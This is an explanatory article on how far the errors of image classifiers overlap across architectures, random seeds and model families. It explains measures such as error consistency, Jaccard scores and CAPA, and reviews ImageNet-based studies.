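# Do image classifiers fail on the same natural photographs? Error overlap across architectures, random seeds and model families

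## What it means for models to fail on the same photographs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list, such as goldfish or acoustic guitar. Researchers usually grade a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it names correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which pictures the classifier got wrong, so two classifiers with the same accuracy may fail on the same photographs or on completely different ones.

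Two classifiers that each mislabel 100 of 1,000 photographs are both 90% accurate, whether they miss the same 100 or have no mistakes in common. Real pairs fall somewhere in between. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) gives an example, though with sketches instead of photographs and with very low accuracies. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, classified about 12% of some 50,000 sketches correctly. A copy of AlexNet, trained further with a penalty for relying on small local patterns, got about 13% right. Both networks were right on 5,025 sketches, AlexNet alone on another 1,098, and the retrained copy alone on another 1,617. Although their accuracies differ by only about one percentage point, there are more than 2,700 sketches that one network got right and the other got wrong. The overlap is still far larger than chance would produce, since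 two networks with these accuracies and unrelated successes would share only about 800 correct answers.

A shared failure is a picture that many separately trained models misclassify. An idiosyncratic failure is one that a single model misclassifies and most comparable models get right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency (κ) in *Beyond accuracy* to measure how far two classifiers' mistakes coincide, correcting for the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. They were interested in whether systems use the same strategy, and they argue that two systems can hardly do so unless they find the same pictures hard. But two classifiers could make identical errors while using different strategies, just as two sorting programs can put every list in the same order by different methods.

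### Why the overlap matters

How far errors overlap determines whether a collection of photographs that fool one model is a hard test for every model or just a list of that model's quirks. Overlap also affects what a test score means. Nearly all testing in the field assumes, as *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains, that the error on a test set estimates the error on future pictures from the same source. If models share their failures, a test set that happens to contain a few too many hard photographs will lower every model's score.

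Overlapping failures matter in practice because they make backup systems less useful. Software engineers have long tried to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote, a method called N-version programming. If three versions each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on only 2.8%. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on 10%, so the two extra versions don't help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a test of whether such failures are independent. Among 24 program versions that failed at all, simultaneous failures were significantly more common than they would be if failures were independent.

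Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, give upper and lower limits on what voting can achieve. They study detectors for driving scenes, but the limits also apply to classifiers. The upper limit, which they call coverage, is the share of cases that at least one version gets right, since no voting rule can recover an error common to all versions. The lower limit, certainty, is the share that every version gets right. If the two 90% classifiers make identical errors, both figures are 90% and combining them gains nothing. If they have no errors in common, certainty is 80% and coverage is 100%. The combined system's accuracy within that range depends on how well it picks the right answer when the two disagree.

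If failures are shared, the results of older models can also be used to predict which photographs an untested model will probably miss. Otherwise, those results give at best a rough idea of how many it will miss.

### Training, scoring and what can vary

A modern classifier is a neural network, which performs a long series of simple calculations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds the network a small batch of labelled photographs and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct labels. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next batch. After many passes through the photographs, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on photographs they kept out of training.

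For each test picture the network gives every class a score. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is more lenient: as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines it, a picture counts as an error only if the correct class is missing from the five highest. For a classifier f and a test set S of pictures x with labels y, top-1 error is

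$$\text{error}(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The overlap between two models depends on the individual ones and zeros, which the sum throws away.

Two models can differ in random seed, architecture, training set or model family. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs. Changing it gives different final weights from the same training recipe. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat the seed as an arbitrary choice that barely changes the score on held-out data but can change how a model behaves on other data. They call a recipe that can produce many such models underspecified. In a small example from a competition entry,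 described in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), two runs with different seeds got the same score but disagreed on 17 items. But all nine runs in the comparison, which covered three sizes of training set, failed on the same 18 items.

A network's architecture is the layout of its computations. A convolutional network, such as AlexNet, VGG or ResNet, slides small filters across the picture and combines the features they detect into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.

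The training set is the collection of labeled pictures that the network learns from. Many classifiers learn from about 1.3 million photographs, but others start from far more. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) tested one network that had first trained on roughly a billion Instagram images with their hashtags.

"Model family" is the loosest of these terms. It covers models that share a lineage of design, training data or pretrained parts, and researchers set its boundaries differently. Geirhos and colleagues count the ResNets as one family and the VGG networks as another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compares much broader groups: convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together. Models from such broad groups often differ in both architecture and training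 data, so a difference in their errors doesn't by itself show which of the two caused it.

### ImageNet and its relatives

Most of the evidence on shared failures comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images that researchers sorted under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. In most papers, "ImageNet" means only the 1,000 classes used in an annual competition that began in 2010. Some of these classes are very specific, and 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds. The 2012 edition became the standard one. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists its contents as 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. Most researchers score their models on the validation photographs, so "ImageNet accuracy" normally means accuracy on those 50,000.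 The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification contest.

Each photograph carries one label. To check the labels, the organisers showed candidate pictures for a class to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the workers voted on whether the object was present. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test photographs by hand and found 5 wrong labels. Even a correct label may not be the only one that fits, because the workers were asked about only one object. A photograph of a desk may contain both a keyboard and a monitor, but only the one named by the label counts as the right answer.

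Other groups have since built more test sets for models that predict ImageNet's classes. Test images are in-distribution if they were produced in the same way as the training images, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Researchers call the difference a natural distribution shift when it comes from how people collected unmodified photographs.

- ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 unmodified photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Recht and colleagues gathered them by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
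- ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to stand. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, used 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's. The photographs are unmodified except for a one-pixel red border, which testers must strip off first.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. All of them fooled the ResNet-50 networks that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used as a filter in *Natural Adversarial Examples*.
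- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, which Hendrycks and colleagues took mostly from Flickr. Many are paintings or cartoons. Some are photographs of physical things, such as toys and origami, but what they show is a likeness of the object.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, from Google image searches, and no ordinary photographs.
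- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation photographs after digital damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and artificial snow, at five strengths each.

The direct evidence on natural photographs comes from ImageNet itself, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Results on the other three datasets can support the same conclusion, but a model may misclassify a charcoal drawing or an image with computer-generated noise for reasons that don't apply to ordinary photographs.

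### Same photograph, same wrong label

Two models can fail on the same photograph and still disagree about what is in it. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, compare this to a multiple-choice exam. A teacher learns more from seeing that two students chose the same wrong answer than from seeing only that both missed the question. The students may share a misunderstanding, or the question may have been ambiguous.

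Error consistency is based only on whether each model was right or wrong on each picture, so a bear that one model labels a cat and another labels a book counts as full agreement. Two models that are both right must have given the same label, but with 1,000 classes there are 999 ways to be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, misclassification agreement, which is how often the two labels match on pictures that both models get wrong, again corrected for chance.

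Models that fail on the same inputs sometimes also give mostly the same wrong labels. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares how ten kinds of model classify each pixel of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light at every point. This task is very different from classifying everyday photographs. In one set of runs, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. Of the resulting 17,790 wrong answers, 83% mistook class 8 for class 15. The reverse mistake occurred only 424 times.

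When several models give a photograph the same label and it differs from the dataset's, they may have learned the same faulty pattern. But the models may instead be right and the dataset's label wrong, and comparing the labels can't distinguish the two cases. The term "shared failure" means only that many models are marked wrong on the same photograph, whether or not they give the same label.

### Where shared failures could come from

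The simplest possible explanation for a shared failure is the photograph or its label. If the object is tiny or half hidden, or the label is wrong, almost any model will be marked wrong, however it was trained.

Shared training data may also explain why models fail on the same photographs. While collecting ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed classifiers associating wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. If most training photographs of nails also show wood, every model trained on them could learn the same shortcut, and all of them may then label a plank without a nail as a nail.

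Another possible cause is the learning algorithm. Most classifiers, even those with very different architectures, learn through small adjustments that reduce a similar loss. This procedure may favour some cues over others, such as texture over shape, largely regardless of the data. These explanations can combine. A model can learn the link between nails and wood only if it is present in the training photographs, but the algorithm must also lead the model to rely on the wood even though the nail is in the photographs too.

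A high overlap doesn't by itself show why models fail together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with language models that estimate quantities. Across 105 pairs of models, the errors on individual questions correlated at 0.827 on average, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Similar training text, the questions themselves, or mistakes in the answer key could produce that correlation. An audit of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%, so bad answers were not the main source. The same may not be true of ImageNet's labels.

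Retraining can help distinguish some of the remaining causes. D'Amour and colleagues reason that if a failure comes from a mismatch between the training data and the task, two identically trained models should both show it. If the training procedure doesn't determine how a model handles the photograph, a new seed may make the failure disappear. Similarly, a failure that persists when the architecture changes but the data stays fixed is not specific to one design, though the photograph, the data or the algorithm could still be the cause. Someone has to look at the photograph to tell a wrong label from a hard picture.

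## How the overlap of two models' errors is measured

To measure overlap, a researcher runs two classifiers on the same photographs and marks every answer right or wrong. Suppose classifier A is 80% accurate, classifier B is 70% accurate, and the test set has 1,000 photographs. The results might look like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| A wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
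| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The two classifiers agree on 740 photographs, if "agree" means that both are right or both are wrong. The observed agreement is therefore 0.74. But two good classifiers agree often even when their errors have nothing to do with each other. If A's result on a photograph gave no hint of B's, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of photographs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which makes a chance agreement of 0.62. For accuracies p₁ and p₂ the general formula is

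$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest excess that perfect agreement would allow:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here the excess is 0.74 − 0.62 = 0.12 and the largest possible excess is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so κ is about 0.32. Geirhos and colleagues adapted the formula from Cohen's κ, a statistic from 1960 that social scientists use to compare how two people answer a questionnaire. In their version the only "answers" are right and wrong, so the number of classes doesn't matter.

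The two classifiers share 120 errors, which is 60% of A's errors, 40% of B's, and twice the 60 that chance would produce. Their κ of 0.32 is therefore not the percentage of errors they share. The correction for chance also matters for the two AlexNets in the earlier sketch example. They agreed on about 95% of the sketches, mostly because both got nearly everything wrong. Chance alone would produce 78% agreement, and their κ is about 0.76.

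The excess can also be written as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In the example, both classifiers are right on 62% of photographs where chance predicts 56%, and both are wrong on 12% where chance predicts 6%. The two surpluses are always equal, because the accuracies fix the totals of the table. Each surplus is the covariance of the two right-or-wrong records, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) accordingly writes κ as

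$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

### Two runs of the same recipe

In this form, κ has a simple meaning for two training runs that differ only in their random seed. Over many runs of the same training recipe, each photograph has an error rate ε, the share of runs that misclassify it. The mean of ε over all photographs, m, is also the average error rate of a run.

Now pick two of the runs. Neither influences the other, so the probability that both misclassify a given photograph is ε². Averaged over the test set, that comes to m² + Var(ε), where Var(ε) is the variance of the per-image error rates. Unrelated errors would give only m², so the covariance is Var(ε). Both runs have an error of about m, so the largest possible excess is 1 − m² − (1 − m)², or 2m(1 − m). The twos cancel:

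$$\kappa = \frac{\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}{m(1-m)}$$

Suppose that 60% of the photographs are missed by no run, 10% by every run, and each of the remaining 30% by half of the runs. The mean error m is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. If ε is the fraction of runs that miss a given photograph, the mean of ε² is 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.175, so the variance of ε is 0.175 − 0.0625 = 0.1125. Dividing this by m(1 − m) = 0.25 × 0.75 gives κ = 0.6.

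κ between seeds measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the photographs. If every photograph had the same 25% chance of being missed, the variance and κ would both be 0. If every run missed only the same quarter of the photographs, κ would be 1. Between these extremes, κ is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between photographs, and the rest comes from randomness in training. Difficulty here includes wrong labels, which raise ε just as half-hidden objects do.

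Very different collections of photographs can also produce the same κ. Suppose that instead of the three groups above, about 36% of the photographs have an error rate of 0.7 and the others are never missed. The mean error is again 0.25 and κ is again 0.6, but no photograph is certain to be missed. A researcher can't distinguish these cases with two runs, but ten runs would all miss about 100 of 1,000 photographs in the first case and about 10 in the second. Researchers therefore need many models to find out how many failures nearly all models share, however precisely they measure κ for one pair.

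The κ between seeds is also a useful yardstick for comparing different architectures. Suppose two architectures have the same average error, each has a κ of 0.6 between its own seeds, and κ across the two is 0.54. That may look like moderate overlap. But even two runs of one architecture reach only 0.6, because of the luck of training. Dividing 0.54 by 0.6 gives the correlation between the two architectures' per-image error rates, 0.9, so they find almost the same photographs hard. (When the two seed values differ, the divisor is the square root of their product.)

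### Unequal accuracies, near-perfect models and small samples

κ can reach 1 only if the two accuracies are equal. Classifier A is right on 100 more photographs than B, so they must disagree on at least 100. Their agreement can't exceed 0.90 and their κ can't exceed 0.28/0.38, or about 0.74. In general, as Geirhos and colleagues show, the observed agreement must satisfy

$$|p_1+p_2-1| \;\le\; c_{\text{obs}} \;\le\; 1-|p_1-p_2|$$

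The upper limit on κ falls quickly as the two models' accuracies move apart. For classifiers with 90% and 60% accuracy, κ is at most 0.29, even if the weaker one misses every photograph that the stronger one misses. A low κ between an old network and a much better new one may therefore reflect little more than the gap in accuracy.

κ also can't fall far below zero when both models are accurate. Two 90% accurate classifiers with no errors in common agree on 80% of photographs, compared with the 82% expected by chance, so their κ is −0.11. A value slightly below zero can therefore mean that the errors don't overlap at all.

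κ is a poor measure of error overlap when accuracy is at or near 100%. If both classifiers are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. If only one is perfect, κ is always 0, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, because the two agree exactly when the other classifier is right, which is as often as chance predicts. If both are just short of perfect, κ is defined, but a single photograph can change it substantially. For example, two classifiers with 99% accuracy each make 10 errors on 1,000 photographs, and κ is about 0.50 if they share five of those errors and about 0.60 if they share six.

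Small test sets also make estimates of κ uncertain at ordinary accuracies. Klein and colleagues recommend measuring this uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws N photographs at random from a test set of N, allowing repeats, and recomputes κ. It repeats this many times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 images, which is wide enough to obscure differences in many published comparisons of models with people. When accuracy is near perfect, small samples also lower the estimate, because some redrawn sets contain no errors by one of the classifiers and so give a κ of 0.

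They advise using at least 1,000 images on which the classifiers are about 75% accurate, and no more than 90%. ImageNet's validation set is easily large enough, with 50,000 photographs. Intervals like these shrink roughly with the square root of the number of images, so an interval of 0.2 at 400 images becomes about 0.02 at 50,000. But redrawing photographs only measures the variation due to which photographs are in the test set. To test whether two architectures fail alike, a researcher also has to train each of them several times, because κ varies with the random seed.

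### κ as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading of the number. Imagine that B copies A's result on a random share of the photographs, right or wrong, and answers independently on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, they agree on all the copied photographs and at the chance rate on the others:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = p_{\text{copy}} + (1-p_{\text{copy}})\,c_{\text{exp}}$$

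Substituting this into the definition of κ gives κ = p_copy. Two equally accurate classifiers with a κ of 0.6 therefore overlap as much as if one had copied 60% of its results from the other.

When the accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor f. For right and wrong answers the factor reduces to

$$\kappa = p_{\text{copy}} \cdot f, \qquad f = \frac{2p_1(1-p_1)}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

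where p₁ is the accuracy of the classifier that the other one copies. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 70%, f is 0.32/0.38, or 0.84, if B copies from A. The copied share is then 0.316/0.84 = 37.5%. On the remaining photographs B has to be right 64% of the time to end up at 70% overall. If A copies from B instead, f is 1.11 and the copied share is only 28.6%. The same table thus supports two different copying stories, although κ is the same in both directions.

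The factor equals 1 whenever the copied classifier is right exactly half the time. Klein and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone comparing several models with one reference choose images on which the reference is about 50% accurate. This is practical for experiments with people, where the researcher can adjust the difficulty, but less so for a fixed test set such as ImageNet's.

Copying is only a way to picture the size of κ. The 60% in the seed example comes entirely from some photographs being harder than others, not from one model copying the other. Real overlap is concentrated on particular photographs, whereas the copy model spreads copied answers evenly over the test set.

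### Raw overlap, Jaccard scores and correlation

Several other measures use the same four counts. The table below gives their values for classifiers A and B, and the values they would have at the same accuracies if the errors were unrelated or overlapped as much as possible.

| Measure | A and B | Unrelated errors | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
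| Jaccard score of the errors | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Correlation of correctness (φ) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Dominance probability | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0 |

Raw agreement is easy to read but mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* points out that two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of items. At 72% accuracy, they would agree on only 60%. A newer, more accurate pair of models will therefore usually show higher raw agreement than an older pair, whether or not its errors are more alike.

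The Jaccard score divides the number of photographs that both classifiers miss by the number that at least one of them misses, here 120/380. (It equals κ in this example by coincidence.) *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses it to compare language models that classify text. The score leaves out the photographs that both classifiers get right, so a large number of easy pictures doesn't dominate the result. But it rises with the error rate even when the errors are unrelated. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) gives k/(2 − k) as the expected score for two independent selections that each contain a fraction k of the items, which is 0.053 when k is 10% and 0.333 when it is 50%. Two unrelated classifiers that are each wrong half of the time would therefore score slightly higher than A and B, even though A and B share twice as many errors as chance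 predicts.

The correlation of correctness, usually written φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros. It has the same covariance on top as κ but a different scale below:

$$\varphi = \frac{\text{Cov}}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

When two models are equally accurate, φ and κ are identical. When their accuracies differ, φ is slightly further from zero, and neither reaches 1 even at the greatest possible overlap. The choice between them rarely matters much. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed both for networks that outline structures in medical images. On five tasks, pairs built on the same pretrained network, or on two from the same release, shared more failures than other pairs. The difference was 0.290 to 0.576 by φ and 0.329 to 0.582 by κ.

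None of these measures handles a large accuracy gap well. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) proposes the dominance probability for such cases, defined as the share of photographs that the weaker classifier gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. It is 8% for B and A, and would be 14% if their errors were unrelated. It is zero when the stronger classifier gets right every photograph that the weaker one does. This is true of the 90% and 60% classifiers with fully nested errors, although their κ is only 0.29.

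### Taking the wrong labels into account

The measures so far ignore which wrong labels the classifiers gave. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) count how often two models give the same answer on the items both get wrong. They prefer this to overall agreement because two accurate models agree often simply by both being right. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when both language models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%.

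The random-guessing baseline doesn't carry over well to ImageNet. With 999 wrong classes, random guesses would match about once in a thousand joint errors. Real classifiers match far more often, because any classifier that misses a photograph of one sled dog is far more likely to answer with another sled dog than with a teapot. Almost any pair of models would therefore look closely related. The misclassification agreement of Xu and colleagues has a somewhat better baseline, which estimates chance from how often each model uses each label on the joint errors. If both often answer "husky", some matches on "husky" will count as chance. Even this baseline ignores what is in the individual photograph, so two models can score well above zero just because most mistakes have one obvious wrong answer.

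Misclassification agreement uses only joint errors, so it doesn't depend on how many there are. Two models might share 3 errors out of 200 and give the same wrong label on all 3. The measure therefore supplements κ but can't replace it. Xu and colleagues also propose a coarser measure, class-level error similarity, for cases where the answers to individual images are lost. It compares how often each model mistakes one class for another. Two models can match perfectly on it while failing on entirely different photographs.

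Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a single measure that combines whether models are correct, which labels they choose and how confident they are. They designed it for language models but also give a version for classifiers. A small change in a classifier's class probabilities can flip its top choice. If two models assign 49% and 51% to the correct class in a two-class problem, κ counts one as wrong and the other as right, even though their predictions are nearly identical.

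CAPA instead starts from the probability that the two models would name the same class if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities:

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{c} p_1(c\mid x)\,p_2(c\mid x)$$

The chance term replaces accuracy with p̄, the average probability that a model gives to the correct class, and assumes that an independent model would spread the rest evenly over the C − 1 wrong classes:

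$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{C-1}$$

CAPA is then the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, as in κ. With two classes and all probabilities at 0 or 1, CAPA equals κ. With more classes, CAPA also depends on which wrong labels the models give. If A and B from the example were ImageNet classifiers that always put their full probability on one class, CAPA would be 0.41 if they gave the same wrong label on all 120 joint errors and 0.14 if their wrong labels always differed.

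Goel and colleagues illustrate the role of confidence with two images and two classes. One model gives the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the two images, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first class is correct only for the first image, so both models are right on the first image and wrong on the second, and κ is 1. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.61 and the chance term is 0.505, so CAPA is 0.21. They take this lower value as a sign that κ overstates the similarity. But comparing the second model with itself by the same formula gives only 0.09, because its probabilities are close to even. A low CAPA can therefore come from low confidence as well as from differences between the models. κ is easier to interpret when studying which photographs models get wrong, while CAPA is more useful when confidence itself is of interest.

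### What should count as chance

Every chance correction compares the two models with a null model, an imaginary pair of classifiers whose errors are unrelated. In the null model behind κ, each imaginary classifier has the same overall accuracy as its real counterpart but is equally likely to be right on every photograph, whether it shows a goldfish in a clear bowl or a lizard half hidden behind leaves. No real classifier behaves like this, so nearly any two competent classifiers will have a κ above zero.

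Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much depends on this choice. They took the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models to another 11,994. They then fitted a null model from educational testing, item response theory, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on both the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question:

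$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly success on the item depends on ability, and Φ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured how strongly the differences correlated between two models. When every item was assumed to be equally difficult, the models appeared strongly correlated. When difficulty was allowed to vary between items, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

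The seed example is the purest case of the same effect. Two runs of that recipe had a κ of 0.6. But within the group of photographs that half of the runs miss, the two runs agree half of the time, as two coin tosses would. In the other two groups, every run gives the same result. The runs therefore agree no more than a null model based on each photograph's error rate would predict. They do tend to fail on the same photographs, as the κ of 0.6 indicates, but their errors have nothing in common beyond the difficulty of those photographs.

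Difficulty also has to be estimated, usually from the models themselves, and this can hide the correlation a researcher is trying to measure. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they fitted the null model to the forests alone, the forests appeared to be independent of one another, because "difficult" meant difficult for forests. After they added the 17 models of other kinds and 25 artificial ones with random successes, the correlation among the forests emerged. By the same logic, a photograph that every convolutional network misclassifies looks intrinsically hard until someone tests a different kind of model on it.

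Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any overlap. If each item has a hidden list of the models that will fail on it, no agreement is left unexplained. They therefore advise researchers to decide on principle which sources of agreement the null model may absorb, to try several null models, and to include a diverse set of models. When they allowed two kinds of ability in their larger set of language models, the models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to any subject they were good at. Treating that split as ordinary ability would have hidden the effect of a shared origin.

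The simple null model behind κ is a reasonable starting point for measuring the overlap between image classifiers, because hard photographs are part of what the comparison is meant to detect. It is less suitable for showing that two models fail together because of something specific to them, such as a shared pretrained part. Choi and colleagues addressed this by estimating difficulty from models outside the comparison. They split eight families of pretrained networks into four used only to measure how hard each medical image was and four whose failures they compared, and repeated this for all 70 possible splits. After they removed the estimated difficulty, the quality scores of networks with a shared origin still correlated more strongly than those of other pairs, in every split and on all five tasks. The average gap grew by 0.071 to 0.417.

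## How much errors overlap across architectures

Classifiers with quite different architectures fail on many of the same photographs. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this on 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet and VGG to ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks. They compared all 2,145 pairs on the 50,000 validation photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, where unrelated errors would have produced 62%. The excess is 0.23 out of a possible 0.38, so κ is roughly 0.6. (This figure comes from the two averages, not from averaging κ over the pairs.)

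The same κ can arise with or without photographs that every model misses, so counts across all the models are more informative. All 66 classifiers were right on 27.8% of the photographs, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%, or about 2,350. If their errors had been unrelated, neither group would contain any photographs. At least 60 classifiers were right on 55.9%, so the 27.8% figure is probably low because of a few weak models such as AlexNet.

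A very different set of models gives nearly the same κ. Mania and colleagues also ran DARTS, which searches automatically for good architectures, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Twenty architectures drawn at random from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the pictures. Chance alone gives 93.8% agreement at this accuracy, so κ is about 0.6, even though the raw agreement is much higher than the earlier 85%.

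### Why similar models wear out a test set more slowly

Researchers have tested many models on the same ImageNet photographs, and each new test is another chance for a model to score better than it should by luck. The usual way to limit this risk is to add up every model's chance of getting a misleading score. Mania and colleagues calculate that, by this method, researchers could test 257,397 models with an accuracy of 75.6% before the chance that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. But if the models are alike, their scores rise and fall together, and the sum counts the same luck many times. If one model's score is close to the truth, a second model that agrees with it on 85% of the photographs is less likely to be far off. Accounting for this similarity allows researchers to test about four times as many models on the same photographs.

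Mania and colleagues get a far larger number, about 100 million models, by assuming that no model misses the easy photographs and that errors are independent on the rest. The counts don't fit that assumption well. With 85% agreement and an average error of 24.4%, the assumption implies that about 65% of the photographs are easy and that each model misses about 69% of the others. Almost no photograph would then be missed by all 66 models, but about 2,350 were. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the models don't err independently on the harder photographs, and argue that this probably raises the safe number further. Both figures are for models that researchers choose without looking at earlier scores. In practice, researchers do look, and the guarantee for that case is weaker.

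### Agreement on drawings and silhouettes

The highest published values of κ between networks come from altered images. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, on line drawings made with an edge detector, on black silhouettes, and on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks had to assign each image to one of 16 broad categories, such as car or dog. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) reports an average κ between networks of 0.48 to 0.67 in these experiments, depending on the type of image.

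Networks from the same family agreed more on average than networks from different families. But the highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different numbers of layers (121 and 18) and connect them differently. The two networks were tested on 160 edge drawings and named only 24% and 20% of them correctly. These figures imply that both were right on about 30 drawings, both were wrong on about 119, and only one was right on about 11. If their errors were unrelated, both would have been right on only about 8. The κ is so high because the two networks recognised the same few drawings, so it is weak evidence about the photographs that good classifiers miss.

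This value is also the largest of 120 pairs, so chance probably inflated it. With 160 images, sampling error alone is roughly 0.1 in either direction, the kind of uncertainty Klein and colleagues warn about. A more precise comparison, on 1,280 of the shape-and-texture pictures, gave a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which has feedback loops and is modelled on the primate visual system. An answer counted as right only if it named the shape, and both networks did so on just 18% of the pictures. Their agreement therefore partly reflects a shared tendency to name the texture.

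Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary ImageNet photographs, but with only 16 broad categories to choose from, the networks were about 96% accurate and made few errors to compare.

### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

The 66 models that Mania and colleagues compared differ in many ways at once. Meding and colleagues trained a base network, a ResNet-18, for 90 passes through ImageNet, and then trained others that each differed from it in only one respect. For some, they changed the starting weights, the order of the photographs, the batch size, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) or the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes). For others, they trained for one or ten extra passes, used only half of the photographs, or replaced the ResNet-18 with a DenseNet-121. All the networks were about 69% accurate (range 65.9% to 71.5%), so unequal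 accuracy hardly distorts the comparison.

κ on the validation photographs was around 0.7 whatever they changed. A different architecture had about the same effect as merely letting the graphics card's arithmetic vary slightly between runs. The results were similar when they started from a VGG-11 and switched to AlexNet, or started from a DenseNet-121 and switched to ResNet-50.

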